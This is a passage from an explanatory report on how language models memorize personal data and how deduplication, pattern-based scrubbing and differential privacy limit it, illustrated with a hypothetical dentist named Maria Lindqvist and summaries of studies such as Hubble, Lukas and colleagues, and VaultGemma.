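This difference may simply reflect how the tests are scored, although it looks as if the model could get from a description to a username but not back again. Both tests measure how probable a description is when it follows a username. The first compares ten descriptions for the same username, and one made up of common phrases can score highest whatever the username is. In the second, the description stays the same and only the username changes, so common phrases give no advantage. WikiMem corrects its scores for a similar reason. The second test is therefore the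 better measure of what the model had linked to each username, though 34% is the highest of several results.

It was also odd that the more strongly the models had memorized the chats, the lower the probability they assigned to the matching descriptions. This may be because, after a familiar username, they predicted the next words of the actual chat.

People who post under a pseudonym face a small risk of being identified. A model trained many times on someone's posts could help a person who knows the poster narrow down a list of usernames, even if no page ever described the poster.

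### One wording or many

A model can store a biography and still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied when models can answer questions about facts they have stored. They trained models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of those people, and then tested them with questions about the other half.

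Models trained on text that described each person in only one way could recite the biographies but failed to answer questions about them. They could answer when the text described each person in several wordings, with the sentences in different orders. Fine-tuning on more questions didn't help if the original training text had lacked variety.

Suppose every copy of Maria's newsletter has the same sentence before her email address. The model can learn to predict the address from that sentence without connecting it to her. If ten pages each use different wording around the address, her name may be the only thing they have in common, so the model has to rely on it. Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of this in models trained on varied text. A simple classifier could read a person's details from the model's internal representation of the name.

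They also found that training a model on varied biographies of some people made it better at answering questions about others whom the text had described in only one way. Web text describes celebrities in many different ways, so a model trained on it may learn to link facts to names in general. That would make it easier to retrieve facts about someone like Maria, even if only one page mentions her.

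*Hubble* repeated part of this at a larger scale, with the biographies placed among ordinary web text. It used an OpenAI model to write a different version of a biography for each appearance, so one that appeared 64 times had 64 wordings. A program checked that every version contained all the facts.

The effect of paraphrasing depended on the cue. Given the whole biography except for one fact, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 100% of the time if it had trained on exact copies and 89% if it had trained on paraphrases. Given only a name, the model trained on paraphrases did better for heavily repeated biographies. That model had never seen the template sentences the testers used, so its result comes closer to a test of association than the other models' results do.

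The smaller, 1-billion-parameter model couldn't write out the facts at all after training on paraphrases, so varied wording may help only if the model is large enough. Both models also trained on paraphrased exam questions with their answers, but they did no better than guessing on the original multiple-choice questions.

### Facts learned in one direction

Word order also matters. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse," in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to generalize to "B is A." If the training text says that a person composed a piece, the model may produce the title when given the composer's name but fail to produce the name when given the title. Models can make the reversal when the sentence is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what they store during training.

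Maria's newsletter gives her name before her address, so a model trained on it should produce the address from her name more reliably than her name from the address. That helps a stalker who knows who she is, but not someone trying to find out who lives at an unfamiliar address. Later researchers reduced this "reversal curse" by also training models on text in reversed order. Pages that give the same facts in both orders should have a similar effect, so the curse probably protects private people, who have fewer such pages, more than famous ones.

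The planted biographies don't test this, because they always start with the name. The two PersonaChat tests don't either, because they ran from username to description.

### Copies of a page and mentions of a person

In most of the experiments above, a copy was an exact repeat of one text. A claim that a model needs 16 copies to learn a fact therefore usually refers to 16 repeats of the same text, rather than 16 different web pages about a person. If three sites archive Maria's newsletter, they add three copies. Pages written about her by her clinic, a directory of dentists and a local newspaper would add three mentions but no copies.

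Copies of a text in the training data mainly help a model recite it to someone who already has most of it. Mentions of the same information in different words seem to be more useful to someone who has only a person's name. Shao and colleagues' Association Easiness Score counts copies and reworded mentions in the same way, so it can't distinguish their effects. Deduplication removes copies but can leave reworded mentions in place.

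A model doesn't necessarily recite a text better because the text is widely discussed. The *Hubble* team planted passages from popular and unpopular books, expecting the models to memorize those from popular books better because other web pages would discuss the books. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger model showed only a slight one. Discussion of a book adds to what a model knows about it but doesn't repeat the passage.

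The paraphrased biographies are only a rough stand-in for real mentions, because each one lists every fact about the person. On the web, the newsletter might give Maria's email address, the directory might give her occupation, and the newspaper might give only her age. A person may be mentioned 16 times, but only once with a given fact. A better estimate of that person's exposure would count the mentions that contain the fact and the number of different ways they word it.

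### Names that appear only in fine-tuning inputs

A hospital might fine-tune a model to read patients' records and suggest follow-up care. The records contain names, but the training never rewards the model for writing one. Some trace of the names could still remain in the model, because training adjusts how it processes its input.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly with small open models and 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. They gave the models the 50 tokens before a name in the records and checked whether the models produced the name. In a second version, they also supplied the name's first letter. Both versions test verbatim extraction, so they don't show what someone could learn from a name alone.

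Without the first letter, the fine-tuned models completed very few names. Llama 3.2 1B got one right both before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the results for the Llama and Gemma models with the first letter included. A model can complete the same name in several places, so the number of different names is in brackets.

| Model | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
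| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

Szep and colleagues interpret the first column as showing that larger models have more capacity to reveal personal data even without fine-tuning. But the records were private, so the models almost certainly hadn't seen them before. These were probably guesses, helped by common surnames or by names that appeared earlier in the same passage, and larger models are better at such guesses.

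Fine-tuning added very little when measured by the number of different names completed. The small Llama and Gemma models gained at most three names, and the three largest models completed fewer than before. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters went from 15 correct completions to 47, but most of the 47 were repeats. Llama 3.2 1B went from 25 to 91 by completing the same number of names more often. This increase was unstable. When the training was repeated from different random starting points, the average was about 46 correct completions, with a standard deviation of 26.

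The fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B assigned higher probabilities to the names in the records. It may have memorized them, or it may have learned how German discharge summaries are written, just as the planted-text models had learned the template of their biographies. Testing the model on records from the same hospital that the team had kept out of training would help separate these explanations.

The results were less reassuring when the team counted matches with any name in the records, not only the right one. By this measure, and without the first letter, matches for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 945 to 4,803. A match with a common surname reveals nothing, but if a hospital's model wrote a rare one such as "Lindqvist" where a patient's name belonged, it might reveal that Maria Lindqvist had been treated there.

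In this study, the number of times a name occurred in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the team extracted it from Llama 3.2 1B. The names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the team made each training adjustment about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and how useful a name is for the task matter more than repetition.

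This seems to contradict the results from planted biographies because the two studies count different things. Szep and colleagues counted how often a name appeared in real records, where frequent names also tend to be common names that appear in particular places, such as headers. They also counted matches with any name in the records, which favours names that are easy to guess. The *Hubble* team changed only the number of copies, and trained their models to predict every word of the biographies. GPT-J also produced over half of the Enron addresses from names alone after Nakka and colleagues fine-tuned it to write out the emails. Retention may therefore depend more on what a developer trains the model to write than on whether the model processes personal data.

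Findings on the effect of language also conflict. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned one model on artificial financial documents in seven languages and extracted more names from the English and Spanish documents than from the German, Italian and Swedish ones, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, found the most leakage in Italian. With five-word prompts, they extracted over 8,000 different passages in Italian and fewer than 1,000 in English. But they fine-tuned a different model for each language, so the result may reflect the models more than the languages. They also extracted medical sentences in general, which is weak evidence about facts linked to particular people.

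### From 8 billion parameters to current models

The planted-text experiments used about 200,000 GPU hours, and no one has published anything comparable for the leading commercial models. Those models are larger, which should make them memorize more, but they also train on far more text, which should make them less likely to retain any given fact. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Rough estimates of how many copies are needed depend heavily on the assumptions. In the 100-billion-token corpus, 16 copies were enough for nearly perfect accuracy with the fullest cues. The same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus, like the one behind Llama 3, would be 2,400 copies. But if each sevenfold increase in model size cuts the number needed to a quarter, as the membership scores suggest, a model with about 400 billion parameters would need around 150.

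That figure combines two tests and extrapolates from two model sizes, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It also applies to someone who already has most of the biography. For someone with only a name, the training data would need to contain more repetitions. Still, a politician's date of birth appears far more than 150 times on the web, while most dentists' email addresses don't. This fits Staufer and Morehouse's finding that GPT-4o was far better at giving celebrities' dates of birth than those of ordinary Europeans.

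Commercial models are also fine-tuned to answer questions and to refuse some of them. Training to answer could make stored facts easier to extract, while training to refuse could hide them. None of the planted-text models had this fine-tuning.

A company could measure these effects in its own models by adding texts about a few thousand invented people to its next training run, randomly varying the number of copies and wordings, and then testing the finished chatbot with only their names. The texts would take up a negligible share of the corpus, and the company could publish the results without exposing anyone because the people don't exist.

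## What deduplication and scrubbing remove

A developer's best chance to keep Maria Lindqvist's email address out of a model is before training starts, while the address is still a string in a text file. Developers commonly delete repeated text from their training data (deduplication), and some also delete or replace personal details (scrubbing). Scrubbing software identifies those details by their form, and neither method is designed to find links between a person and a fact.

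### Finding repeated text

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, described two methods that many developers have since adopted.

To find exact repeats, the deduplication software joins the whole corpus into one long string and lists every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end. The suffixes of "banana" are "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a". Sorting the list alphabetically puts suffixes that start the same way next to each other, so a single pass finds every repeat. If two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the software deletes the run from one of them and leaves the rest of both unchanged.

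To find pages that are similar but not identical, they break each page into its overlapping five-token sequences. For two pages with sets of sequences $A$ and $B$, the similarity is the share of all their sequences that both pages contain:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of web pages would take far too long. A technique called MinHash instead gives each page a signature of 9,000 numbers, computed so that two pages agree on any one number with probability $J$. The software splits the signature into 450 groups of 20 and looks closely at two pages only if they agree on a whole group, which happens with probability

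$$1-(1-J^{20})^{450}.$$

Suppose two websites archive Maria's newsletter with different menus around it. If the pages' similarity $J$ is 0.8, the deduplication software has a 99.5% chance of comparing them. That chance falls to about 30% at 0.7 and about 1 in 2,300 at 0.5. If the software does compare the pages, it drops one of them if turning one page into the other would take fewer edits than a fifth of the longer page's length.

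These methods catch different duplicates. In C4, a large collection of web pages, Lee and colleagues found that 3% of the pages were near-duplicates and 7% of the tokens belonged to exact repeats. One 61-word sentence of wedding-design advertising appeared 61,036 times. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a multilingual collection whose builders first used another hashing method, which wrongly matched long documents. For documents over 6,000 characters, they switched to matching long strings and found that about 22% of the data was duplicated.

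### How much less the models copied

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 dataset and on two deduplicated versions. They had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and measured the share of tokens in runs of 50 or more copied from the training data. After one training pass through the data, the share was 1.93% for the original, 0.19% with near-duplicate pages removed, and 0.14% with exact repeats removed.

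Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, explained why the drop was so large. In the models they tested, a sequence that appeared 10 times in training came out about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Cutting ten copies of a sequence to one should therefore reduce how often a model reproduces it by far more than a factor of ten. When they generated a million passages from two of Lee and colleagues' models, the one trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, and the one trained on C4 with exact repeats removed produced 68,090.

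A later comparison found a much smaller benefit. EleutherAI trained a second set of Pythia models on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, and *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that these models memorized only slightly less than the originals. They went through their smaller corpus one and a half times, which may have offset the benefit. The deduplication removed near-duplicate documents but left passages repeated across otherwise different pages.

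All of these results concern long passages. Kandpal and colleagues chose 400 characters because the deduplication had ignored repeats shorter than 50 tokens. "Maria Lindqvist, ml4471@example.com" is much shorter than 50 tokens. If her sailing club printed this line at the bottom of 500 otherwise different pages, exact matching would leave all 500 copies in place, and a count of long copied passages would not include the line by itself.

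### Ten pages about one person

Now suppose that ten pages, including a race report, a directory of dentists and an interview in a local newspaper, mention Maria and her email address in different words. No two share 50 tokens in a row or have a high $J$, so all ten stay in the corpus. As with the paraphrased biographies, these are also the pages most likely to teach a model to connect her name with the address.

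Deduplication can remove a fact by accident. Lee and colleagues noticed that many near-duplicates in C4 were machine-generated pages that differed only in names, places or dates. If Maria's clinic used one template for all its dentists' pages, the software might keep a colleague's page and drop hers, which would protect her.

### Near-copies

Texts with a few words changed fall between exact copies and new wordings. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such texts contribute to memorization. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens, added altered copies of them to the training data of four small open models, and used membership inference to test how well each model had memorized the original passages. They then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

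With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, a near-copy counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it counted as 0.13 to 0.19. So nine near-copies of Maria's newsletter, each with a tenth of the text changed, would strengthen a model's memory of the original about as much as five or six exact copies.

Paraphrases had less effect. Those written by three language models had between 0.13 and 0.34 times the effect of an exact copy, and the ones that kept more of the original word sequences had more effect. Copies with 15 tokens replaced by random ones had a stronger effect (0.43) than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements garbled the meaning.

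These results are compatible with those for paraphrased biographies because Shilov and colleagues tested memory of one particular passage, and a paraphrase gives the model little training in predicting that passage. Their results show that deduplication leaves more verbatim memorization than developers might expect, but they don't measure association.

Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose creators had already removed near-duplicate documents. They took 100 sequences that each still appeared about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the corpus for variants. From this search, they estimated that the full corpus contained about 4,000 additional near-copies of each sequence within 14 edits. Also removing exact 50-token repeats would still leave about 2,500 variants within 20 edits. They deliberately chose heavily repeated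 sequences, so these figures don't describe a typical sentence about a private person. In an earlier version of the work, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), they found that almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in the Pile had a near-copy with at most four tokens changed.

Private individuals can produce near-copies of the same text without publishing anything. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) gives the example of someone who updates the same tax documents with a chatbot every month. If the company trains on those chats, deduplication may treat each version as new text.

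### How detectors find personal data

Scrubbing is more direct than deduplication because it targets the personal information itself. Email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses have recognizable forms, so software can search for them with patterns, such as a run of letters or digits followed by @ and a domain. Subramani and colleagues wrote patterns for the Pile and added rules to reduce false alarms. One rule rejects a phone number if its area code doesn't exist, and another rejects it if the nearby text suggests that it is a part number. They checked a sample of the results by hand to estimate how many were real.

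| Type | Detections in the Pile | Estimated real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 22% |
| The same, with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Deleting everything the phone number detectors flagged would mostly remove strings of digits that aren't phone numbers. One false alarm was 2147483647, a number that programmers often use and that starts with 214, a Dallas area code.

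The table covers only false alarms. Subramani and colleagues did not measure how many real addresses and numbers their software missed, which matters more to the people concerned. The software's phone patterns cover only the United States and Canada, so they aren't designed to find Maria's Swedish number. A pattern that looks for @ would also miss her email address if the newsletter had printed it as "ml4471 at example dot com", as many sites do to avoid spam.

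Names are harder to remove because they have no fixed form, and many are also ordinary words. Named entity recognition software uses a trained model to label names from the surrounding text. Shilov and colleagues note that this software makes mistakes, that what counts as personal depends on context, and that models trained on scrubbed text remain open to privacy attacks. Subramani and colleagues say such tools, including Microsoft's Presidio, are also too slow for a whole pretraining corpus. Developers who scrub web-scale data therefore tend to rely on pattern matching, which leaves in names, occupations, home towns and anything else without a standard format.

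Even a good detector gives limited protection to someone whose details appear often. If Maria's email address appears once on each of ten pages, and the detector catches 95% of mentions and misses the rest at random, there is about a 40% chance that it misses at least one. Real misses are less random, because a detector that fails on "at example dot com" will fail on every page that uses that format.

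### What the remaining details give away

Scrubbing can also leave enough behind to identify someone. Suppose the software removes Maria's name, address and phone number from the newspaper interview but leaves the details that she is a dentist in Uppsala and won a certain regatta in a certain year. Anyone with the race results can look up her name. The web-searching agents that identified Hacker News users also worked from profiles without direct identifiers.

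The scrubbed interview no longer helps a model connect the name "Maria Lindqvist" with her age. But a user who knows about the regatta could still use it as a partial cue to get her age from the model.

If scrubbing software removes only part of an identifier, the rest may still be useful to a stalker. An area code gives a rough location, and the last few letters of an email address can reveal a country. Subramani and colleagues found that Pythia models reproduced the correct area code about five times as often as the full phone number.

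### Addresses that surface after later training

A model's answers about one person can also depend on other people's data in the training set. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus into Wikipedia passages and fine-tuned models on the result, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Each address appeared only once in the data, so there were no repeated addresses for deduplication to remove.

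The researchers saved a copy of the model after each tenth of training. They prompted each copy with 25,000 ten-token snippets of random web text and counted how many of the inserted addresses appeared in the output. The original model had produced none of them.

Some addresses did not appear in the model's output just after it had trained on them, but did later, once it had trained on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization. It accounted for up to a third of the addresses the models memorized, and the researchers saw the same pattern in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

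To check whether these addresses had simply needed more training to surface, the team took four of them and repeated the later training seven times for each, using different text. On average, an address surfaced in only 35.7% of the repeats, so the particular text mattered. When the team instead removed any later text that contained the names in the addresses and trained again, only 10 of the 177 addresses that had surfaced late still did.

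If Maria's address were maria.lindqvist@example.com, a model might therefore start to produce it after training on emails from other people called Maria. A company that tested the model before that training would not have found the address. An address like ml4471@example.com has less in common with other people's, so the model may be less likely to start producing it this way.

Some of the late addresses may have been guesses. Borkar and colleagues counted any output that matched an address in the training data, and a model that was just trained on text about many Marias is more likely to put together a common address by chance. Removing the text about other Marias would stop such guesses as well as real recall. Counting matches with similar addresses that were not in the model's training data would show how many to expect by chance.

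### Adding and removing other people

The team then tested what happens when a company retrains a model from the same starting point with more people's data. They fine-tuned ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses and each later one on the previous model's addresses plus another 10%. With sampling limited to the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model trained on half the addresses produced 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them produced 283.

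Part of this increase was in addresses of people who had been in the data from the start. The model trained on everyone produced over seven times as many addresses from the first 10% as the model trained on that group alone. In 41 of 45 such comparisons, adding other people's addresses led the model to produce more of those already in the data.

Removing addresses from the data led the model to produce others. Borkar and colleagues found every address that the model produced in response to the 25,000 prompts, deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but the same prompts now produced others that had not appeared before. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also caused new ones to appear.

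Retraining always changes a model slightly, so some new addresses might have appeared anyway. The team therefore retrained five models without deleting anything. In all five comparisons, the models retrained after a deletion revealed more addresses than these controls, whether the team had deleted the extracted addresses or random ones. The first model had given the newly exposed addresses relatively high probability, so they were probably already close to appearing.

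Adding people's data to a corpus and removing it can both expose other people. The most likely explanation is that the total number of exposed addresses falls as a company removes more personal data, but the particular people exposed change each time. Scrubbing a whole corpus should therefore help most people in it, but a company that honours a small batch of removal requests could expose someone who made no request. To find out, the company would have to test whether the new model exposes anyone whose data remained.

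Borkar and colleagues measured these effects by prompting models with random web text. They did not ask the models for a named person's address, so their results don't show whether a stalker looking for Maria would benefit.

### Asking for a person after deduplication

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that trains otherwise identical models with and without deduplication and then asks them about people by name. The large reductions in copying therefore don't show that deduplication makes a model less able to associate people with facts about them.

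In the closest test, *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 Enron emails containing 24,480 different addresses, one of which appeared 879 times. They then fine-tuned a second model after removing the email headers that contained repeated addresses. Given 16,000 snippets of web text, the first model produced an average of 0.308% of the addresses (about 75) over the course of training, and the second produced 0.084% (about 21).

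Joshi and Smith deleted headers, where Enron emails put names next to addresses. Huang and colleagues' most successful prompt also imitated a header. A test with names might therefore have shown a large drop in association, but it would have measured the effect of deleting the lines that link names to addresses, which ordinary deduplication of web pages doesn't do.

Joshi and Smith's own method keeps the first appearance of each address and replaces the others with invented ones built from parts of real addresses. It did better still, at 0.049%. But it can leave a real person's name beside an invented address, and a model might learn that pairing. They did not test for this. If a model gave out the wrong address for Maria, her private messages could go to a stranger.

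Indirect evidence suggests that association would survive deduplication. *FictionalQA* (2025), summarizing earlier research, notes that models do better on knowledge tests about things their training data mentions often, and that careful deduplication reduces memorization while often improving overall performance. If deduplication removed most of what models know about the world, their performance should have fallen. But those tests mainly cover well-known subjects, which appear on many differently worded pages. Deduplication could remove much more of what a model knows about someone whose address appears only in copies of one newsletter.

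Deduplication also can't prevent guesses like those Luo and colleagues found, because a model can make them about people who aren't in its training data.

A direct test would take fairly little work. Both sets of Pythia models are public, and Nakka and colleagues have already tried name-only prompts on Pythia. Running those prompts on both sets would give a first estimate, although the deduplicated models' extra half pass through their training data would complicate the comparison.

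### What each step can be relied on to do

Deduplication reliably reduces how often a model recites long passages that were repeated word for word in its training data. That alone makes it worth doing, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments it didn't make the models worse at predicting text. But developers can't count on it to hide any particular person's details.

Pattern-based scrubbing can remove email addresses written in the usual form, whatever the wording around them. It protects Maria's address better than deduplication does, and would work best if she gave the company the exact string to search for before a training run. Her occupation and home town stay linked to her unless the company also removes her name, and scrubbing can't be relied on to find every mention of her name. Neither scrubbing nor deduplication changes a model that has already trained on the newsletter.

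## What differential privacy guarantees about a person

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a trained model, whatever the record contains. Unlike deduplication and scrubbing, it can protect Maria Lindqvist even if software doesn't find the text that could expose her. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proposed the idea in 2006, and developers can now train language models with it. How well it protects Maria depends on what developers count as a record, because her details may be in several.

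### The definition

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $Y$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in Y]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in Y]+\delta.$$

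*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) describes $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) as the privacy budget and $\delta$ (delta) as the likelihood that the guarantee fails. Smaller values of both mean stronger protection.

Let $Y$ be all the models that would give Maria's email address to someone who asked for it using her name. Suppose training without the sailing club's newsletter would produce such a model once in 10,000 runs. If epsilon is 2, adding the newsletter can raise that rate to at most $e^{2}$ (about 7.4) in 10,000, plus delta.

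The same factor limits what anyone can learn by studying the model. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that the newsletter was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. Setting delta aside, nothing the investigator does with the model can multiply those odds by more than 7.4, which would make them 7.4 to 99, or a probability of about 7%. This limit holds for every wording and any number of prompts, unlike the result of a recall test.

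### Clipping and noise

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with an algorithm called DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of records and computes a gradient, a long list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter to make the batch's text more probable. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, write out the private version, which works like this:

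1. The software picks records for the batch at random, giving each the same small chance.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit $C$, the software shrinks it to length $C$, which is known as clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is a setting the developer chooses.
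4. It divides the result by the batch size $B$ and uses it to adjust the model.
5. A separate program, the privacy accountant, works out how much of the budget all the steps together use.

If $\nabla_x$ is the gradient for record $x$, the software adjusts the model by

$$g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{x}\nabla_x\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert\nabla_x\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

Suppose $C$ is 1 and the gradient for Maria's newsletter has length 5. Clipping divides every number in it by 5. If no other record in the batch pushes the model towards her address, the total push has length at most 1, and the noise can hide it. If a thousand records push the same way, as they might for a common Swedish spelling, the total can reach 1,000 while the noise stays the same size.

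Choosing records at random adds protection, because an outsider can't tell which steps used the newsletter. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, is the largest open language model trained this way from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, 100,000 steps and batches of about 518,000 sequences. By a rough calculation, any one sequence had a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch and was used about four times over the whole run.

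### One sequence or one person

Researchers call the record in the definition the privacy unit. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's software packed short documents together and split long ones, so a unit might hold several newsletters or only part of a court judgment. The guarantee for each unit has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$.

If five sequences mention Maria, taking her out of the data means removing five records. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of $e^{2}$, so removing all five can change it by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The investigator's odds of 1 to 99 could then become 222 to 1.

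The table shows how quickly the limit loosens. Its last column applies to someone who has one guess at the four digits in ml4471@example.com and already knows the rest of the address.

| Sequences about Maria | Highest possible belief that they were in the data, starting from 1% | Highest possible chance of guessing the digits, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.5% |
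| 3 | 80% | 4% |
| 4 | 97% | 30% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 90% |

For five sequences, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Omitting delta makes little difference because delta stays below one in a million even for five sequences.

These figures are ceilings, and they would be the same even if a model trained on all five sequences and retained nothing about Maria. The usual way of calculating a ceiling, which multiplies epsilon by the number of copies of a text, can also set it too high. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that for two or more copies, the difference the copies make to a model's score on the text is always below the limit this method gives. For Maria's digits, multiplying epsilon by five would give a ceiling of 99.995%. Applying the limit one sequence at a time gives the 90% in the table, which is lower but still high.

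Even one web page can count as several units. Google's training mixture sampled some documents as many as seven times, though it sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times each, and each repeat counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. For a newsletter sampled seven times, the exponent would be 14. The unit is also easy to describe imprecisely. Ramesh and colleagues describe the unit in their fine-tuning experiments as a 512-token sequence in one place and as a whole document in another, so a long article could count as several units or only one, depending on the description.

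### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy compares a model trained on a dataset with one trained on the same dataset minus one record. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the second model could also produce. No value of epsilon prevents guesses based on Maria's surname or her employer's usual email format, because those guesses don't depend on her record.

The second model also learns from other pages about Maria. Che and colleagues prove an upper bound on someone's chance of extracting a secret. The bound depends on how well that person could already guess the secret, and related text elsewhere in the training data counts as part of this prior knowledge. If nine other pages print Maria's address, the guarantee for the newsletter means only that the newsletter adds little to what those pages already reveal.

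The guarantee also covers only the training run that used it. If Maria's clinic takes an ordinary pretrained model and fine-tunes it on its letters with DP-SGD, this gives the letters some protection but does nothing for the newsletter in the pretraining data. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. Ramesh and colleagues' results support this, since GPT-J wrote about as accurately on subjects from its pretraining after fine-tuning with differential privacy as after ordinary fine-tuning.

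### Fine-tuned models in 2023

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues measured how much personal data such a guarantee keeps from leaking. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on European human rights cases, the Enron emails, and online reviews of healthcare providers. They trained some models normally, some with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8 for each record, some on scrubbed text, and some with both protections.

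They tried three attacks:

- **Extraction:** the model wrote about 4 million tokens without a prompt, and the team counted how many of the personal items in the training data appeared.
- **Reconstruction:** the team took a training sentence, blanked out a name and tried to recover it. They had the model propose 64 names and chose the one that made the whole sentence most probable.
- **Inference:** the team again blanked out a name, but chose from a list of candidates that included the right one.

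They excluded anything GPT-2 could produce before fine-tuning. The table gives the results for the 774-million-parameter model on the court cases. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| | No protection | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal items extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Names reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
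| Right name chosen from 100 | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Differential privacy removed most of the leakage but left about 3% of the personal items extractable. Repetition in the training data is a likely reason, because the protected models never produced items that had occurred only once, while the unprotected models sometimes did.

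Some of the 3% may be chance rather than recall, because a model that has learned which names are common in European court cases will sometimes write a real one by luck. Excluding names that GPT-2 produced before fine-tuning doesn't rule this out. On the Enron emails, the protected model produced no real phone numbers but did produce real email addresses, which typically resembled their owners' names and so were easier to guess. The 8% for choosing from 100 candidates is harder to attribute to chance, because random guessing would score 1%.

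Scrubbing probably looks better in this comparison than it is, because Lukas and colleagues used the same software to remove names and to look for leaked ones. A name the software failed to recognize could be missed both times. They concluded that developers need both scrubbing and differential privacy. This seems right because scrubbing can remove a name from every page where the software recognizes it, while differential privacy gives some protection to details that no software recognizes as personal.

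The membership result shows that a model can leak far less than its formal limit allows. An epsilon of 8 would allow the investigator's belief that a particular record was in the training data to rise from 1% to 97%, yet the attack did no better than chance. A stronger attack might have done better, but the formal limit alone would have suggested that this model offered almost no protection.

None of the three attacks tests association, because extraction has no target and the other two start from a sentence in the training data.

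### VaultGemma and repeated text

Google gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each of roughly a million samples of its training data and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. *VaultGemma* reports that no continuation matched, even when up to 10% of the text was allowed to differ. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some of its training text in the same kind of test.

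The samples came from across the whole dataset, so most were probably passages that occur rarely. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of 14,460 passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

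A model can sometimes complete a passage it has never seen, and nobody outside Google can check which of these passages were in VaultGemma's training data. But when Diwan and colleagues entered the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a long string of effectively random characters, VaultGemma produced the second half, which is very hard to explain as a guess.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is weak for a text that appears in five sequences, but it means Google's result of zero is weak evidence about repeated text. Differential privacy can't account for the whole difference between 7.6% and 10.9%, because Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large, and larger models memorize more.

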